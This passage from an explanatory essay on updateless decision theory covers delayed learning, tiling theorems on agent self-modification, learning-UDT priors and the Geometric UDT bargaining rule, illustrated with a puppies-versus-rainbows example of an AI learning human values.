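Every schedule except the last eventually lets a confirmed hypothesis count, however long the hypothesis is. But the requirement sets no deadline, so a schedule can meet it and still be too slow to help an agent with a finite life. A fully updateful agent also meets the requirement, but Demski has slower updating in mind, so that an agent facing a series of muggings with separate coins would learn to pay. A delay doesn't protect Alice from her neighbour, because a normal neighbour who knows her schedule can start building his record earlier.

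#### The cost in consistency

An agent that learns with a delay will disagree with its later self. In the third row of the table, the agent can foresee at step 100 that it will stop paying at step 10,000. Suppose each payment is $100 and would have earned the agent $10,000 on the other outcome. Under the agent's current probabilities, each later payment has an expected value of $4,950, so it would pay up to that much per step for a contract, or a change to its own code, that forced it to keep paying.

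The imaginary critic in Demski's essay argues that any departure from updatelessness creates an incentive of this kind. Demski replied in 2024 that nobody had proved that updateless agents lack this incentive. If people can see that a broad prior makes it hard for an updateless agent to learn, the agent can probably see this too, and may want to change itself.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) later proved several results of the missing kind in *Understanding Trust*. They say that an agent's properties "tile" if the agent has no motive to change them. Their simplest theorem is about an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. It assumes only that payoffs depend on what an agent does, not on how it comes to do it.

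The proof replaces any self-modification in a policy with a pretence that looks the same from outside, and writes the acts that the modification would have forced directly into the policy. The agent's outward behaviour is unchanged, so its expected utility is too. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying, because one calculation settles everything in advance and no earlier self has to trust a later one.

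Trust matters more for an agent that chooses each act separately. Suppose such an agent must press a red or a green button on two occasions, and forgets the first press before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it will press red on this one too. It would do better to turn itself into an agent that chooses a whole policy.

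One of the theorems for these agents assumes that they have no such coordination problems. Another covers agents that reason about their later choices, but only when each self-modification changes a single response. This second theorem also requires the agent to know how valuable its later choice will be before knowing what the choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

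These results apply to an agent that uses a single prior throughout, so they don't cover one that learns with a delay. They support the critic's claim that updateless agents are stable, but such an agent judges every modification by the prior it already has. An updateless Alice whose prior gives H negligible weight sees no reason to change, because neglecting H is the best policy according to that prior.

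#### When predictors take evidence into account

Demski and colleagues want a really bad prior not to interfere too much once better information arrives. They illustrate this with a counterfactual mugging that uses a biased coin. The agent starts by treating every bias as equally likely and sees some demonstration tosses. On the toss that counts, the predictor asks the agent for $10 if the coin lands heads and may pay the agent $100 if it lands tails.

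In one version, the predictor considers only what the agent would do after the demonstration that actually occurred. The agent should then estimate the bias and refuse to pay if the probability of heads is above 10/11, as it would be after ten heads in a row. In the other version, the predictor pays with a probability equal to the chance that the agent would hand over the $10, averaged over all possible demonstrations. The agent should then pay even if it has seen a thousand heads.

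Evidence can therefore reduce some losses across branches. Suppose predictors under R react to what Alice would do after an observation only when that observation has occurred. Then her expected loss shrinks as the observation becomes less probable under R.

#### A prior that allows learning

The essay also considers keeping the agent fully updateless and choosing its prior more carefully. Under a requirement called learning-UDT, for every n there must be a time after which all the agent's decisions are best according to P_n. This includes P_0, the agent's original prior, so the same acts must eventually be best according to both that prior and the agent's later probabilities. This is possible only if the prior limits how much branches continue to affect one another.

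The critic objects that such a prior is delusional unless reality has the same limits. Demski concedes for the sake of argument that reality doesn't rule out endless muggings or Lizard Worlds, and compares the restriction to the common assumption in the study of learning that the world contains no inescapable traps. It is an open problem whether a rich prior can meet the requirement. A universal prior includes worlds whose predictors keep reacting to the agent forever. If a designer had to remove those worlds to satisfy learning-UDT, the agent would be unaware of them in the ordinary sense.

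### Bargaining among hypotheses

One could also keep the prior and combine the hypotheses differently. Suppose an agent with $500 receives five requests for $100, all based on the same coin toss. Each payment would have earned it $10,000 had the coin landed the other way. Demski's 2024 essay suggests maximising the product of the money in the two branches instead of the average. If the agent also has $500 in the other branch, paying k times gives (500 − 100k) · (500 + 10,000k), which is greatest when k is 2, so the agent pays twice and then stops.

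*Geometric UDT*, which Demski published in November 2025, develops this into a general rule. It divides the prior into hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on, and takes as a fallback π_b the policy that an updateful agent would follow. The agent then chooses the policy π that maximises

Π_i [E(u | H_i, π) − E(u | H_i, π_b)]

Each factor is the gain in expected utility over the fallback if H_i is true. The formula is the Nash bargaining solution, which economists use to model negotiations, with the hypotheses in place of people. As one commenter pointed out, the product of two losses is positive, so the rule must also exclude any policy that has lower expected utility than the fallback under any hypothesis.

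The prior weights don't appear in the formula, because each expectation is calculated as if its hypothesis were true. A hypothesis with a weight of 2^-1000 therefore counts as much as one with a weight of one half.

#### Puppies and rainbows

The essay's main example is an AI that will learn whether people value puppies or rainbows. Under nosy hypotheses, whichever people value is equally worth making in both universes.

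| Policy | Value if people value puppies | Value if people value rainbows | Expected value at even odds | Expected value with puppies at 2^-1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 0 | 200 | 100 | About 200 |
| Always make puppies | 180 | 0 | 90 | About 10^-299 |
| Make what people value | 90 | 100 | 95 | About 100 |

An ordinary updateless AI makes rainbows everywhere. An updateful AI learns within three seconds what people value and makes that, so its policy, shown in the last row, is the fallback. Since more puppies always mean fewer rainbows, no policy improves on the fallback under both hypotheses, and the AI keeps to it. People who value puppies get 90, whereas they would get nothing from the ordinary updateless AI.

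In this example the fallback provides all the protection, and bargaining adds nothing. Bargaining could help if each universe were better suited to making what people in the other value. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the puppy universe could hold rainbows worth 150 and the rainbow universe could hold puppies worth 150. Under the rule, the AI would make rainbows in the universe where people value puppies, and puppies in the universe where people value rainbows. The value under the puppy hypothesis would rise from 90 to 150, and under the rainbow hypothesis from 100 to 150.

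If the puppy hypothesis in the original example has a weight of 2^-1000, the ordinary updateless AI still makes rainbows everywhere, and the case for doing so is much stronger than before. The bargaining AI makes puppies for people who value them, as long as the evidence in their universe amounts to well over 1,000 bits.

With only 900 bits of evidence, even an updateful AI would be almost sure that people value rainbows. The fallback would then be to make rainbows everywhere, which is already the best policy under the rainbow hypothesis, so there would be nothing to bargain over. Demski mentions another fallback, Thompson sampling, which picks at random. Under that fallback, with 998 bits of evidence, the puppy hypothesis would have a probability of one in five and a fallback value of 18. With either fallback, a long hypothesis starts to affect the choice at the point where it would for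 an updateful agent.

#### How to divide the prior

The plain product depends on how one divides the prior into hypotheses. If one splits the puppy hypothesis in two by adding an irrelevant detail, its gain appears twice in the product. Since a universal prior contains infinitely many near copies of every hypothesis, the outcome could depend mainly on how finely one divides them.

*Geometric UDT* offers a second formula that reduces this problem by raising each factor to the power P(H_i), the hypothesis's prior weight. Two halves of a hypothesis, each with half the weight, then contribute exactly what the whole would. But the prior weights now affect the choice again. In the example with the made-up figures, if puppies have a weight of 2^-1000, nearly all the benefit of the exchange goes to the rainbow hypothesis. Its value rises to about 190, while the value under the puppy hypothesis stays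 within about 10^-299 of the fallback. The long hypothesis is still protected by the fallback but gets almost none of the further gains.

#### Hypotheses that block every bargain

The rule has a bad consequence in Chicken. An updateful Alice yields to anyone who dares, so her fallback is a loss of 1 against every opponent. If she always dared, she would do better by 1 against a normal opponent but worse by 9 against a crazy one. If the two opponents are separate hypotheses, the rule forbids her to dare, even if the crazy one has a weight of 2^-1000. A universal prior always contains crazy opponents, so she yields to every normal opponent who exploits this by daring.

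The counterfactual mugging raises the same difficulty if the coin's two outcomes count as separate hypotheses, because paying makes the agent worse off under one of them. Demski noticed this in 2024 and suggested that agents might accept some muggings as part of a larger bargain. If a single hypothesis covers both outcomes, paying has an expected gain of $450 and the rule allows it.

*Geometric UDT* acknowledges a further problem when two hypotheses have exactly opposite values, so that whatever is better under one is worse under the other by the same amount. A policy that makes no difference under either gives a product of zero, however much it would improve matters under all the other hypotheses, so the rule is indifferent between that policy and the fallback. If every hypothesis about values has an exact opposite, any policy that is better than the fallback under one hypothesis is worse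 under another.

That is normal for a universal prior over worlds and values together. Adding a few bits to a program that specifies what the agent will observe and what is valuable can reverse the values without changing the observations, so no evidence can distinguish the two hypotheses. The agent can then use only its fallback, so it makes puppies when the evidence favours puppies, assuming that the reversed hypothesis is longer and therefore less probable. The long hypothesis is still protected, but only because the agent now behaves like an updateful one.

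Demski suggests that the policy might only need to be optimal for a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen so that it very probably includes human values. If the designer chose the coalition by prior weight, a hypothesis with a weight of 2^-1000 would be among the first left out, and it would lose even the protection of the fallback. If membership depended on current probabilities, evidence could bring the hypothesis into the coalition, but other agents could then exploit how the agent responds to evidence.

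#### Whether always making rainbows is a mistake

One reader of *Geometric UDT* argued that always making rainbows is the right answer. If it doesn't matter under either hypothesis which universe the AI is in, the AI has no reason to find out, and rainbows take fewer resources to make.

Demski answered that if even odds are the best description of what people want, the AI should make rainbows. But the odds may instead describe people's uncertainty about their own true values, and then making rainbows everywhere is an avoidable catastrophe if those values favour puppies. Demski compared the approach to that of a statistician who supposes that there is a true frequency and looks for methods with guarantees about it, and wrote that "Geometric UDT is better according to your true values, whatever they are".

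The figures in the example don't support this. If people truly value rainbows, always making rainbows is worth 200 to them and the bargaining policy only 100. The guarantee holds only relative to the updateful fallback. The reader also pointed out that learning what people value increases expected value only if the hypotheses aren't nosy, and Demski begins to concede this in an unfinished draft posted with the reply.

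Another reader proposed a simple fix in which the AI tries to make only its own output, not all of reality, match the values it observes. This would remove nosiness that comes from the AI's values, but nosiness can also come from how the world works. *Geometric UDT* gives the example of a powerful being in the puppy universe that simulates the rainbow universe and creates or destroys puppies according to what the AI does there. Demski rejects giving all nosy hypotheses a probability of zero because human values may be nosy.

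The reader's objection is much stronger when the puppy hypothesis has a weight of 2^-1000. By its own prior, the bargaining AI gives up 100 with near certainty to gain 90 with a probability of about one in 10^301. Anyone who fully trusts that prior should agree with the reader. Defending the AI's choice requires a reason to think the prior was wrong about puppies, and the example's only such reason is the evidence that an updateless agent declines to use.
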